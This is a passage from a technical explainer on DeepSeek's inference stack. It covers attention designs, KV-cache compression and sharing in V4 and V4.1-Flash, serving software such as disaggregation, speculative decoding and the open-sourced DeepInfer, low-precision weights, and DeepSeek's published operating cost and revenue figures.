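Reading and arithmetic can overlap, so the slower of the two determines the speed. MLA is 3.6 times as fast as GQA on the H800, but GQA is 2.2 times as fast as MLA on the H20. Real servers also spend time on the experts and on communication, which narrows the difference. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1 so that the same weights could run with either MLA or GQA, and on eight H20s GQA produced 22% to 35% more output at equal batch sizes. StepFun, another Chinese developer, likewise estimates in *Step-3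 is Large yet Affordable* (2025) that V3's attention costs several times more on chips weaker than the H800. For this reason, Z.ai cut the number of heads by a third, which reduces the arithmetic in decode and leaves the cache unchanged.

Speculative decoding also uses up the spare arithmetic capacity. When the model checks several drafted tokens, one read of the cache serves all of them, but each token needs its own dot products. Meng and Pan calculate that on an H800, checking two tokens per step instead of one multiplies attention throughput by only 1.22. On Nvidia's newer Rubin chips, MLA with 8-bit numbers needs 484 operations per byte, well within the chip's 911. With four tokens per step it needs 1,934, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Ni and colleagues avoid this by doing the arithmetic in 4 bits as well.

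MLA does slightly more arithmetic than standard attention during prefill, because the model rebuilds the keys and values in full. *Compressed Convolutional Attention* (Figliolia, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) points this out and presents a design from the American company Zyphra that runs the whole attention step on compressed lists, which saves arithmetic in prefill too. The paper reports better quality than both GQA and MLA at the same cache size.

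### The price in software

MLA needs its own kernels, the low-level programs that run on the GPU, because it uses the same latent vector for keys and values, which an ordinary kernel reads from separate places. This sharing complicates low-precision storage. A 4-bit format gives each block of 16 numbers a common scale, but attention combines the latent numbers in two directions, along each token's vector for the scores and across tokens for the values. Ni and colleagues had to design square blocks of 16 by 16 numbers that work in both directions.

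MLA also makes it harder to split one conversation across several GPUs. With GQA, each GPU takes some of the heads and stores only the keys and values of those heads' groups. In MLA, every head needs the whole latent vector, so every GPU must keep a full copy. In Meng and Pan's eight-GPU setup, each GPU stores 1,152 bytes per token and layer with MLA but 640 with GQA-style attention, so MLA's memory advantage disappears. Zadouri and colleagues reduce the copying by dividing the latent vector into two parts that serve different heads, and report quality similar to MLA's.

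A provider can avoid the copies by giving each GPU whole conversations, but then a single GPU does all the attention work for each user. Ni and colleagues got the most output per GPU from R1 this way at speeds up to about 250 tokens a second per user. Above that speed, splitting the heads over eight GPUs worked better, despite the copies.

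## Sparse attention and the V4 designs: reading less of a long text

Latent attention makes each cached token smaller, but V3 still compares every new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. DeepSeek reduced this growth in three steps. V3.2 compares each new token with only a selection of the earlier ones, V4 merges neighbouring tokens to store less, and V4.1-Flash has many layers share the same cache.

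### Why long histories dominate an agent's costs

V3 does about 37 billion multiplications for each token, roughly one per active parameter. Attention adds about 8.5 million more for each earlier token in the text, because each of the 128 heads in each of the 61 layers does 1,088. Once a text is longer than about 4,400 tokens, this takes more arithmetic than the rest of the model. At 100,000 tokens it takes 850 billion multiplications, 23 times as many as the rest, and the chip has to read 7 GB of cache for each token it writes. In prefill, the model does this work for every token of the prompt, so a prompt twice as long needs four times as much attention arithmetic.

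An agent builds up a long text and resends it at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens of tool results and model output. The final request contains 200,000 tokens, and over the whole session the server receives 10.1 million input tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. Franzen (2026), in a VentureBeat article on the launch of V4.1-Flash, makes the same point about agents that keep working on one code repository. The KV cache saves the server from recomputing the other 98%, but the server still has to store the cache, load it before each step and search it for every token the model writes.

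### V3.2: a cheap search before the expensive reading

V3.2 introduced DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which reduces the cost of the search. A small component called the indexer gives every earlier token a rough score, and the layer then runs full attention on the best-scoring ones only. V4 kept the indexer, and DeepSeek gives its equations in *DeepSeek-V4*:

1. The server caches a short extra key for each earlier entry, 128 numbers long in V4.
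2. For the current token, the layer computes a set of short queries and a weight for each query.
3. It takes the dot product of each query with the entry's short key, replaces negative results with zero, multiplies each result by its query's weight and adds them up. The sum is the entry's score.
4. It keeps a fixed number of entries with the highest scores and runs full attention on them.

Suppose an entry's short key is (1, 2), the queries are (3, 0) and (−1, 0), and their weights are 0.5 and 2. The dot products are 3 and −1. The second becomes zero, so the score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

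In V4-Pro, scoring an entry takes 8,192 multiplications (64 queries × 128 numbers), which the hardware can do in 4-bit precision. Full attention to the same entry takes 131,072. Because the number of selected entries is fixed, the amount of computation for full attention stops growing with the length of the text.

Scoring still takes more compute as the text gets longer, because the indexer scans the whole text for every new token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), an outside study that ran V4-Flash on two B200 GPUs, therefore counts the positions the indexer scans separately from the entries attention reads. It proposes a method in which the model declares which parts of the text it needs, so that the indexer has fewer positions to scan.

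The indexer can also wrongly give a low score to an important passage. That layer then leaves the passage out, although other layers make their own selections and may still include it. The model has to learn to select well. DeepSeek trained V4 with ordinary attention for the first trillion tokens, then gave the indexer its own short training stage before turning on sparse attention.

Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache. The server has to keep every token's entry in case a later token selects it, and storing the short keys makes the cache slightly larger.

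### V4: one entry for several tokens

V4 stores fewer entries. It uses two kinds of attention layer, which alternate through most of the model:

- **Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA)** merges every 4 tokens into one entry. The indexer then selects the best 512 entries in V4-Flash, or 1,024 in V4-Pro.
- **Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA)** merges every 128 tokens into one entry. So few entries remain that the layer reads all of them and needs no indexer.

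To merge tokens, the model computes a list of 512 numbers for each token, along with weights that add up to one across the group, and takes the weighted sum. If the first numbers in four tokens' lists are 2, 4, 0 and 10, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the merged entry starts with 3.2. The weights depend on the text, so the model can learn to keep more of the tokens that matter. In CSA, each merged entry also draws on the four tokens before its own group.

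Merging tokens loses detail, and a token can't attend to a group that is still incomplete. Every layer therefore also attends to the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form, a method called sliding-window attention. The cache for this window stays the same size however long the text grows.

The cache savings can be calculated from DeepSeek's published settings. Each cache entry takes 576 bytes, and a CSA entry needs 64 more for its short key. V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers, so it stores 30 × 640 / 4 + 31 × 576 / 128, or about 4.9 KB per token. The CSA layers account for nearly all of this, so using HCA in the other half of the layers makes the cache almost half the size it would be with CSA in every layer.

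DeepSeek says that V4-Pro's cache is 10% of the size of V3.2's, and V4-Flash's is 7%. Both figures imply that V3.2 needs about 49 KB per token. That is less than V3's 70 KB, probably because V3.2 already kept most of its cache in 8-bit numbers. DeepSeek also estimates that V4 needs about 2% of the cache required by grouped-query attention with eight groups in 16-bit numbers.

The 27% claim is about arithmetic. At the full context of 1,048,576 tokens, V4-Pro's settings imply these multiplications for each new token:

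| Part of the work | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Active weights | 49 billion |
| Scoring entries in the CSA layers | 64 billion, in 4-bit numbers |
| Reading all entries in the HCA layers | 33 billion |
| Reading selected entries and the last 128 tokens | 5 billion |

Latent attention as V3 uses it would need about 8.9 trillion multiplications at this length. DeepSeek's 27% figure is relative to V3.2, which already avoids most of that work by reading selectively. V4-Pro still does less arithmetic than V3.2 because its indexer scores a quarter as many entries and runs in only half the layers. Scoring takes more multiplications than any other step at this length, even though each score needs few.

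### V4.1-Flash: reading the prompt with half the layers

V4.1-Flash has 40 layers. DeepSeek calls the first 20 the encoder and the last 20 the decoder, and it calls the whole design a causal encoder-decoder. "Causal" means each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the cache stays valid as the text grows. Prompt tokens go through only the encoder, except for a short stretch at the end of the prompt, while each token of the answer goes through all 40 layers. The model therefore has 8 billion active parameters for input and 16 billion for output.

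An ordinary model needs a prediction only after the last prompt token, but it runs its upper layers on the whole prompt because each layer computes the prompt tokens' keys and values from the output of the layer below. V4.1-Flash instead computes the decoder's keys and values directly from the encoder's final output. This works because, after 20 layers, that output already combines each token with information from earlier text. DeepSeek also trained the model in this form, so the encoder learned to include what the decoder needs in its output. The drawback is that the decoder layers can use distant text only as it was represented halfway through the model.

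*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits the idea to YOCO, a 2024 design by Sun and colleagues in which the upper half of a model reuses the cache of the lower half.

Sliding-window attention needs an exception, because each decoder layer computes keys and values for the most recent tokens from its own input. The server must therefore also run the end of the prompt through the decoder. An exact result would require processing the last 2,560 tokens, since each of the 20 layers looks back a further 128. DeepSeek processes only the last 128 and accepts an approximate result.

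The saving depends on how much of the input is new. If one token passing through one layer counts as one step, an ordinary 40-layer model needs 80,000 steps for 2,000 new tokens. V4.1-Flash needs 2,000 × 20 + 128 × 20 = 42,560, a saving of 47%. With only 200 new tokens, it needs 6,560 steps instead of 8,000, a saving of 18%. Exact processing of those 200 tokens would take 55,200 steps, far more than the ordinary model's 8,000.

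### Sharing one cache among many layers

*Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) points out that the split alone does not shrink the cache. Encoder layers still keep caches of the usual size, and each decoder layer would need its own cache too if it computed its own keys and values from the encoder's output.

V4.1-Flash saves memory by having layers share entries. The first two layers use only the sliding window. The other 18 encoder layers form three groups of six, and in each group the first layer stores one entry for every two tokens while the other five reuse its entries. In the decoder, the first layer stores one entry per token, and the other 19 reuse those. Only four of the 40 layers therefore store long-range entries:

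3 × 1/2 + 1 = 2.5 entries per token

Each entry has 512 numbers of 4 bits each, a short key of 128 more 4-bit numbers, and some scaling factors, for a total of 356 bytes. At 2.5 entries per token, that is 890 bytes per token.

Layers can share entries and still select different parts of the text. According to the V4.1-Flash report, sharing one selection across the whole network limits performance, so the decoder makes a new selection every four layers. To limit the computation this takes, the decoder's first layer scores the whole text and passes on a shortlist of up to 16,384 positions, from which later layers choose their 512 entries. DeepSeek calculates that when a text grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter.

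Sharing also let DeepSeek merge fewer tokens into each entry. V4 merged 4 or 128, while V4.1-Flash merges 2 in the encoder and none in the decoder. V4.1-Flash therefore keeps a more detailed record of the text than V4 in a quarter of the space.

For a conversation of 500,000 tokens, the differences are large:

| Model | Entries stored per token | Cache per token | Cache for 500,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
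| V3 | 61 | 70 KB | 35 GB |
| V4-Pro | 7.7 | 4.9 KB | 2.5 GB |
| V4-Flash | 5.4 | 3.5 KB | 1.7 GB |
| V4.1-Flash | 2.5 | 890 bytes | 445 MB |

These figures leave out the sliding windows, which add a few megabytes at most. V4.1-Flash's cache is 79 times smaller than V3's. It stores 24 times fewer entries per token, and each entry is 3.2 times smaller, mostly because of lower precision. The 457 GB that V3's weights leave free on a server with eight H200 GPUs could hold the caches of 13 such conversations at V3's size, or about 1,000 at V4.1-Flash's. With a cache this small, weights and batch size limit the number of users instead, according to vLLM.

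### Engram: looking up common phrases

Engram is DeepSeek's name for the lookup tables that hold V4.1-Flash's other 196 billion parameters. The model uses one set of tables at layer 1 and another at layer 14, counting from zero. Unlike the KV cache, the tables are learned in training and are the same for every user.

At each token, Engram takes the last two, three and four tokens and turns each sequence into eight table addresses by a fixed rule. It fetches a row of 256 numbers from each address, and a learned gate controls how much of the result is added to the token's own list of numbers. Engram therefore reads 3 × 8 × 256 = 6,144 numbers per set of tables, or about 12 KB per token from tables that take up 196 GB. This is meant to let the model look up familiar patterns instead of reconstructing them in its layers.

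The addresses depend only on the tokens, so a server can work them out early and fetch the table rows from its ordinary memory while the GPU does other work. vLLM's settings for H200 GPUs keep the tables in ordinary memory, which frees 23.6 GiB (25 GB) on each of the four GPUs.

Providers still need room to store the tables. HelixML (2026), a company that hosts AI models, reported in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* that the model's files take up 475 GiB, too much for the four GPUs it wanted to use for each copy, which have 382 GiB of memory in total. DeepSeek's comparisons of V4.1-Flash with V4 can't show how much Engram adds to quality, because the models also differ in architecture, size and training data.

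### Savings counted in operations and savings measured on hardware

DeepSeek calculated most of the savings above from the designs:

| Saving | Size | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro's arithmetic per token at a million tokens | 27% of V3.2's | Count of operations |
| V4.1-Flash's arithmetic for reading a long new prompt | about half that of an ordinary design | Count of layers |
| V4.1-Flash's arithmetic per output token, from 4,000 to a million tokens | up by a quarter | Count of operations |
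| V4.1-Flash's cache | 890 bytes per token | Storage format |
| V4.1-Flash's cache in vLLM on H200 GPUs | at least 2 KB per token | Memory reported for a working setup |

The operation counts may overstate the savings in time. DeepSeek counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, which is right only for chips that run 4-bit arithmetic four times as fast as 16-bit. The counts also leave out the time spent gathering selected entries from scattered memory locations. HelixML warns that active parameters do not measure speed either, so the 8 billion and 16 billion figures do not show that an output token costs exactly twice as much as an input token.

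Cache sizes are more dependable, because anyone can work them out from the published settings, and a smaller cache directly frees memory. But the full saving requires serving software that supports the compact format. On H200 GPUs, vLLM reports 38.5 GiB of cache space per GPU for about 20 million tokens, or at least 2 KB per token. At that size, the 500,000-token conversation takes up about 1 GB, more than twice DeepSeek's figure but still about 34 times less than with V3. vLLM's settings for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips store the main cache in 8 bits, and a similar choice on the H200 would explain much of the gap with DeepSeek's figure.

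DeepSeek measured the performance of sparse attention on hardware by benchmarking V3.2 on H800 GPUs. When it launched V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek said that tests by several parties had put the model ahead of V4-Pro on speed, cost and total running time, but the announcement did not name the parties or give their results.

### Whether the models still find what they need

A model that reads less of a text may miss something, and DeepSeek tested for this with three benchmarks. LongBench-V2 consists of questions that require understanding long documents. In MRCR, a test from OpenAI, a long conversation contains several similar passages, and the model must reproduce a particular one. CorpusQA consists of questions whose answers depend on a large collection of documents.

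| Model | LongBench-V2 | MRCR, 1M tokens | CorpusQA, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.2 | | |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 44.7 | 78.7 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 51.5 | 83.5 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 45.2 | | |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 76.3 | 53.8 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | | 92.9 | 71.7 |

The LongBench-V2 scores are for base models, before the training that turns them into assistants. The other two columns show finished models, with the DeepSeek models and Claude at their highest reasoning effort. DeepSeek ran all the tests, including those of the closed models.

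V4-Pro scored above Gemini and below Claude on both million-token tests, so a model with this design can have strong recall. But its recall falls as the text gets longer. In the hardest version of MRCR, with eight similar passages, V4-Pro stayed above 0.82 out of 1 up to 256,000 tokens and dropped to 0.59 at a million, according to Hugging Face. The 83.5 in the table is much higher, so it probably averages over shorter texts or easier versions. The drop matters when comparing prices at a million tokens.

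The scores also drop when reasoning is turned off, from 83.5 to 44.7 for V4-Pro on MRCR and from 60.5 to 15.5 for V4-Flash on CorpusQA. A user who needs reliable recall therefore has to pay for reasoning tokens, which offsets some of the saving on input.

None of these tests isolates the effect of the attention design. That would require training two models on the same data, one with full attention and one with sparse attention. The comparison between V3.2 and V3.1 comes closest, because their architectures differ only in the attention, and DeepSeek reported no substantial loss in V3.2. V4-Flash beat V3.2 on LongBench-V2 with far fewer parameters, but it also had better training data, which could hide a loss from compression.

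The evidence is most limited for V4.1-Flash, the model with the smallest cache. DeepSeek's list of tests for it includes neither MRCR nor CorpusQA. It scored about the same as V4-Flash on LongBench-V2, although it is almost twice as large and did much better on other tests, such as HumanEval (79.4 against 69.5). It also beat V4-Pro on HumanEval but trailed it by 6.3 points on LongBench-V2. The smaller cache may weaken the model's understanding of long texts, or larger models may simply do better on LongBench-V2.

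V4.1-Flash's strong results as an agent can't settle the matter. With a context window of a million tokens, it solved 90.6% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, against 87.9% for V4-Pro. DeepSeek attributes essentially all the gains from the later stages of training to better data and training tasks. The October update supports this explanation, since it changed only the weights, not the architecture, and the score on the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 rose from 31.2 to 42.3. According to Franzen, early outside evidence pointed to good performance for the price but not to a clear lead in quality.

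DeepSeek says that in conditions it has not tested, V4.1-Flash's indexer might select the wrong passages, and the model's approximate handling of the last 128 tokens might cause errors when a conversation resumes from a stored cache. It reports that the approximation has a negligible effect on answers and that it simulated part of the approximation during training, but it gives no scores for models with and without it. HelixML proposes a test that any provider could run, comparing the model's answers on the same long tasks with no cache, with a complete cache and with only the long-range part of the cache.

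## Serving software and low-precision arithmetic

The designs described so far determine how much arithmetic and memory each token needs. The serving software determines how much of a chip's time is spent on that work rather than waiting. The final request of the agent session in the previous section illustrates what the software does. Its prompt has 200,000 tokens, of which the model read 198,000 in earlier steps and 2,000 are new.

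### Separate machines for prefill and decode

DeepSeek runs prefill and decode on different groups of machines, which is called disaggregation. If the same chips did both, a long prompt would delay every answer in progress. Separate groups also let the provider choose the number and type of chips for each phase. When LMSYS, the research organisation behind the serving program SGLang, ran V4-Pro on Nvidia's H20 chips, it used the 96 GB version for prefill and the 141 GB version for decode. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) attributes this choice to the KV cache, which a decode chip has to hold for every active conversation until the answer is complete. DeepSeek uses a third group of machines to process images for V4.1-Flash.

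DeepSeek did not invent disaggregation. NVIDIA's *Example Workload* credits the general case for it to DistServe, an academic system. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the standard architecture for serving language models.

The agent's request therefore goes to a prefill machine first. That machine loads the stored cache for the 198,000 old tokens, runs the model on the 2,000 new ones and sends the complete cache over the network to a decode machine, which generates the answer.

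### Keeping the cache on disk

A stored cache is usable only if it matches the new prompt exactly from the first token, because each token's keys and values depend on everything before it. An agent program that puts the current time at the top of every prompt gets almost no cache hits.

Long agent sessions produce far more cache than a server's memory can hold, so DeepSeek keeps it on solid-state disks for at least 72 hours. DeepSeek (2025) published the file system it uses, 3FS, and reports a peak of more than 40 GiB a second to one machine for cache lookups. At that speed, the cache for 198,000 tokens would load in about a third of a second at V3's 70 KB per token (13.9 GB) and in about 4 milliseconds at V4.1-Flash's 890 bytes per token (176 MB).

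Cache loading speed matters because agents reuse nearly all of their input. In the coding-agent sessions that Wu and colleagues recorded, a session averaged 157 rounds and a prompt averaged 32,700 tokens. Only 429 of those tokens were new, so the cache covered 98.7%. Such requests need little arithmetic but a lot of loading, which Wu and colleagues estimate for V3.2 at about 22 GB of cache per quadrillion operations. DeepSeek reports a top speed of 1.35 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second on a GPU of the H800's generation. A server with eight such GPUs running at that speed would need to load 238 GB of cache a second, but its storage connection carries at most 50 GB a second, so the GPUs would be idle about four fifths of the time.

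Sparse attention made this bottleneck worse because it cut the arithmetic but left the cache the same size. V3, with full attention, needs only about 5 GB of cache per quadrillion operations, while V3.2, with sparse attention, needs 13 to 36 GB, depending on prompt length. Models with larger caches need even more, such as 39 to 60 GB for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B over the same range of prompt lengths. Wu and colleagues, several of whom work at DeepSeek, relieve the bottleneck by also loading cache through the decode machines, whose storage connections are mostly idle, and sending it to the prefill machines over the faster network between GPUs.

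V4.1-Flash stores an eighth as much cache on disk as V4-Flash, according to the V4.1-Flash report. Smaller long-range entries account for a factor of four. The other factor of two comes from no longer storing the sliding window, which holds the uncompressed entries for the last 128 tokens in each layer. V4 saved a copy of the window at the end of every prompt and every answer. If a window entry takes 576 bytes, like a long-range one, each copy takes 3.2 MB across V4-Flash's 43 layers. An agent step with 2,000 new tokens would then add 7 MB of long-range cache and 6.3 MB for two window copies, so the windows would take up nearly half the space.

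Agents use a window copy only within minutes of its creation but may need the long-range cache days later. DeepSeek now keeps the window copies in a tenth of each server's ordinary memory and deletes them after a few minutes. If a session resumes after that, the server rebuilds an approximate window by rerunning the last 128 cached tokens through the encoder.

### Spreading the experts over many chips

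On the decode machine, the request joins a batch with many others. Mixture-of-experts models need very large batches to be cheap to serve, and expert parallelism makes these possible by spreading the experts over many chips.

V4.1-Flash has 384 routed experts per layer and uses six of them for each token. If each GPU handles 100 conversations, eight GPUs process 800 tokens per step, and each expert receives 12.5 of them on average. With 128 GPUs, a step processes 12,800 tokens and each expert receives 200 on average. Each GPU then holds three experts per layer instead of 48, so it reads a sixteenth as many expert weights to serve the same 100 conversations.

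DeepSeek recommends running V4.1-Flash with decode groups of 64 to 128 chips and prefill groups of two to eight, according to Leiphone's *DeepSeek 又一开源重器！深挖 DeepInfer 究竟藏着多少技术狠活？*, a Chinese article on the code. Prefill groups can be small because a prompt supplies thousands of tokens at once. Tencent Technology's *38美元，DeepSeek算了一笔赚钱的账* reports that prefill can run on ordinary eight-chip servers, while decode uses "supernodes", in which a fast network links all 64 to 128 chips.

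The chips have to exchange tokens in every layer, and DeepSeek avoids most of the delay by overlapping the exchange with the arithmetic. Its software divides the experts into small waves. While one wave computes, the tokens for the next wave arrive and the results of the previous one leave. If sending takes 4 milliseconds and computing takes 6, the layer takes little more than 6 milliseconds instead of 10. DeepSeek found that sending does take less time than computing in V4. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the method made general inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on Nvidia and Huawei chips.

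The server's ordinary processor (CPU) chooses the requests for each step and records the results. In a simple design, the GPU waits while the CPU does this. DeepSeek's software has the CPU prepare the next batch while the GPU is still computing the current one. The number of tokens each conversation will gain in the current step isn't known yet, so the CPU reserves cache space for the most it could gain, and the GPU corrects the lengths when the results arrive.

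### Balancing the load in three places

Chips that exchange tokens in every layer have to wait for the slowest one. If the average chip in a group has 200 tokens to process and one has 300, the step takes 50% longer than it would with an even load. DeepSeek balances the load in three places.

In prefill, requests differ in length and in how much of the prompt is already cached, so the software distributes them by the amount of computation they need. In decode, each active conversation adds one token per step, but cache sizes differ, so the software evens out both the number of conversations and their total length, as *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes.

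The third balancer, which DeepSeek published in February 2025, distributes experts across chips. The bias method from the section on mixture-of-experts evens out expert use over training, but live traffic can differ from the training data. During an hour with many programming requests, for example, the experts that specialise in code receive more tokens than the rest. The balancer places copies of the busiest experts on additional chips and arranges the others so that each chip has about the same load.

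### Fewer bits per number

Storing each number in fewer bits saves memory and lets the chip read it faster. It also speeds up the arithmetic if the chip has circuits for the smaller format.

V3 stores most of its weights in an 8-bit floating-point format (FP8), which takes half the memory of the 16-bit format that was usual before it. DeepSeek did most of V3's training arithmetic in FP8, so the published weights lose nothing in conversion. In the V3 report's smaller test runs, the training loss with FP8 stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16 bits.

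V4 stores its experts' weights in 4 bits each (FP4). In the format DeepSeek uses, a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 or one of their negatives. To cover weights of other sizes, each block of 32 weights shares a scale, a power of two by which the chip multiplies the stored values. Suppose a block contains the weights 0.30, −0.12, 0.04 and 0.01 and has a scale of 1/16. Dividing by the scale gives 4.8, −1.92, 0.64 and 0.16, which round to 4, −2, 0.5 and 0. The chip then computes with 0.25, −0.125, 0.031 and 0.

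Rounding errors this large can damage a model that was trained without them. DeepSeek therefore uses quantisation-aware training, in which the model makes predictions with rounded weights while the software applies corrections to a more precise copy. Because the corrections are based on the rounded model's mistakes, training moves towards weights that still work well after rounding. A developer can also round a finished model, but its weights will not have been adjusted for rounding.

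Storing the experts at lower precision reduces the hardware a provider needs to serve V4-Pro. At one byte each, the model's 1.6 trillion weights would take up 1.6 TB, more than the 1,128 GB of memory in a server with eight H200 GPUs. The experts make up 97% of the weights and take 4.25 bits per weight, including the scales. If the remaining weights take one byte each, the total is about 870 GB, which fits in one such server.

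V4.1-Flash's 4-bit format reduces memory use more than it speeds up arithmetic. According to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026), the model multiplies 4-bit expert weights by 8-bit token data, but the fastest 4-bit circuits on Nvidia's Rubin chips need both in 4 bits. V4.1-Flash also stores long-range KV cache entries in 4 bits and converts them to a larger format before computing with them, so even chips without 4-bit circuits benefit. DeepSeek added 4-bit caching during the later stages of training and reports only a marginal loss of quality, without giving scores. It kept the sliding window in 8 bits because the window was more sensitive to rounding.

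### Guessing the next tokens

Speculative decoding uses some of the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small draft module guesses several tokens ahead, and the full model checks the guesses. If the module proposed "course" with a probability of 0.8 and the full model gives it 0.6, the server keeps the word with a probability of 0.6 / 0.8 = 75%. If the full model's probability is equal or higher, the server always keeps the word. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining drafts and takes a replacement from the full model. Every possible answer has exactly the same probability as it would if the full model wrote one token at a time, so drafting doesn't change the quality.

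V3's draft module, called multi-token prediction, proposes one token per step. DeepSeek trained it together with the model and still used one-token drafts when it released the V4 preview. A fixed draft of three or five tokens would have reduced the service's total output at busy times.

Longer drafts can reduce the output of a busy GPU. Suppose a GPU needs 20 milliseconds per step to read from memory and can process up to 100 tokens in that time. With 20 users and no drafts, it writes 20 tokens per step. If it also checks four draft tokens for each user, it processes 100 tokens in the same 20 milliseconds. If three tokens per user survive on average, including the one the full model supplies itself, output triples to 60. With 100 users, the GPU is already full without drafts. Checking four draft tokens for each user means processing 500 tokens, which takes 100 milliseconds and yields 300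 tokens, or 60 per 20 milliseconds, compared with 100 without drafts.

Speculative decoding helps least when batches are large, and large batches make tokens cheap. Its main benefit is faster output for each user. A provider can use that speed to lower costs by putting more users on each chip until each user's speed falls back to where it was.

DSpark, which replaced multi-token prediction two weeks after the V4 preview came out, adjusts the number of drafts to the load. Its module guesses five tokens in a single pass, which is fast but can produce nonsense because it guesses each token independently. Where the text could continue with either "of course" or "no problem", the module might draft "of problem". A small extra component fixes this by adjusting each guess to fit the word before it.

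DSpark also estimates each draft's chance of acceptance. The full model keeps a draft only if it also accepts all the earlier ones, so if the first three have chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the third has a 0.36 chance of being kept. The scheduler ranks all users' drafts by this probability and adds them to the batch as long as the expected output per second rises. With 80 users in the example above, it would fill the 20 spare places with the 20 of the 320 drafts most likely to be kept.

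In live traffic at moderate load, DSpark checked four to six tokens per request, compared with two for the old method. It checked fewer as the load rose. Cheng and colleagues report that V4-Flash users got answers 60% to 85% faster at the same total output. They also found that predictable text benefits most. In tests with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and a fixed draft of seven tokens, each step produced 5.6 tokens on mathematics, 5.1 on code and 3.5 on chat.

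### What DeepInfer contains and leaves out

On 20 October 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software that runs its own service. It combines the fast GPU programs DeepSeek released earlier with expert parallelism, the CPU scheduling described above and DSpark. A companion tool, deepseek-recipe, converts requests and answers the same way that service does, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

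*DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services* (Riley, 2026) reports that DeepInfer supports only one model, V4.1-Flash, on Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Huawei's Ascend 950. It does not support Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800 and H200. All the published benchmarks were run on Nvidia chips, and two features that keep outputs identical from run to run work only on those chips. DeepSeek promises to add code for its future models. *DeepSeek Opens Production Inference Code for Huawei Ascend Chips* (EconoTimes) reports that DeepSeek had also published production-grade code for Ascend by 1 December.

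Three parts of DeepSeek's system are missing:

- the system that stores and manages the KV cache
- the software that coordinates separate machines for images, prefill and decode
- the balancing of requests across copies of the model

DeepSeek says the cache and balancing code depend too closely on its internal infrastructure to publish, though it has described how both work. It gave a similar reason in April 2025 for not releasing its engine, which it had built from an early version of vLLM. The engine has most of what it needs to run prefill and decode separately, but operators have to supply the coordination.

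The cache system is probably the most important missing piece for anyone who wants to match DeepSeek's costs on agent work. Without one, a server would have to recompute the 98.7% of input that DeepSeek loads from disk. Operators also need a lot of traffic, because DeepSeek describes no efficient setup with fewer than 128 GPUs, half of them for prefill and half for decode.

### What other models can use

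Most of these techniques don't depend on DeepSeek's models:

| Technique | Models that can use it |
|---|---|
| Separate prefill and decode machines | Any language model |
| KV cache on disk | Any, but a large cache is costly to store and slow to load |
| Planning the next batch during the current one | Any |
| 8-bit and 4-bit weights | Any, with the least loss if the developer trains for the format |
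| Speculative decoding, including DSpark | Any, with a draft module trained for that model |
| Expert parallelism, overlapped communication and expert balancing | Mixture-of-experts models with enough traffic |
| Rebuilding the sliding window from 128 tokens | Models that combine a sliding window with a separate long-range cache |
| Running the prompt through half the layers | Models with a design like V4.1-Flash's |

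Other developers' models already use several of these techniques. vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes how engineers combined disaggregation with speculative decoding for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. A conversation arriving from a prefill machine needed only one token computed in its first decode step, while the others in the batch also had drafts to check, and this mismatch slowed the whole batch. DSpark, DeepSeek's drafting method, is easy to transfer to other models because DeepSeek trains it after the main model, whose weights stay fixed. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on three Qwen3 models, DSpark produced 16% to 18% more tokens per step than the best earlier method of drafting in a single pass.

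V4.1-Flash doesn't need DeepInfer either. In *Inference Serving Configurations*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis lists a setup that runs it on vLLM and Nvidia's Dynamo software. The setup uses four Rubin GPUs for prefill and four for decode, with DSpark and a 4-bit KV cache.

DeepSeek's code is harder to reuse than its techniques. A developer whose model differs from V4.1-Flash in attention, expert layout or number format would have to rewrite many of DeepInfer's GPU programs, because DeepSeek gets much of its speed by merging many small operations into a few large programs written for V4.1-Flash. Most of the model's layers run as only 15 such programs in prefill and 11 in decode.

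## DeepSeek's published operating figures

DeepSeek has twice published figures from its own service. In early 2025 it gave one day's traffic and chip use for V3 and R1, and in October 2026 it gave the daily traffic of a V4.1-Flash cluster and the revenue that traffic would earn at list prices. Outsiders can't see the records behind either disclosure, but they can check whether the numbers add up, whether the hardware could have handled the traffic, and how much the headline figures depend on assumptions.

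### One day in February 2025

DeepSeek (2025) ended a week of software releases with an overview of the system that ran V3 and R1. Atlas Cloud, a company that rents out GPUs, reproduces the figures in its article *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*. They cover the 24 hours from noon on 27 February, Beijing time. The service used an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight H800 GPUs. It received 608 billion input tokens, of which 342 billion were cache hits, and generated 168 billion output tokens.

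DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour and counted no other cost:

226.75 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

For revenue, it priced every token as if a customer had bought it from R1:

| Token type | Tokens | R1 price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,880 |
| Other input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,920 |
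| Total | 776 billion | | $562,100 |

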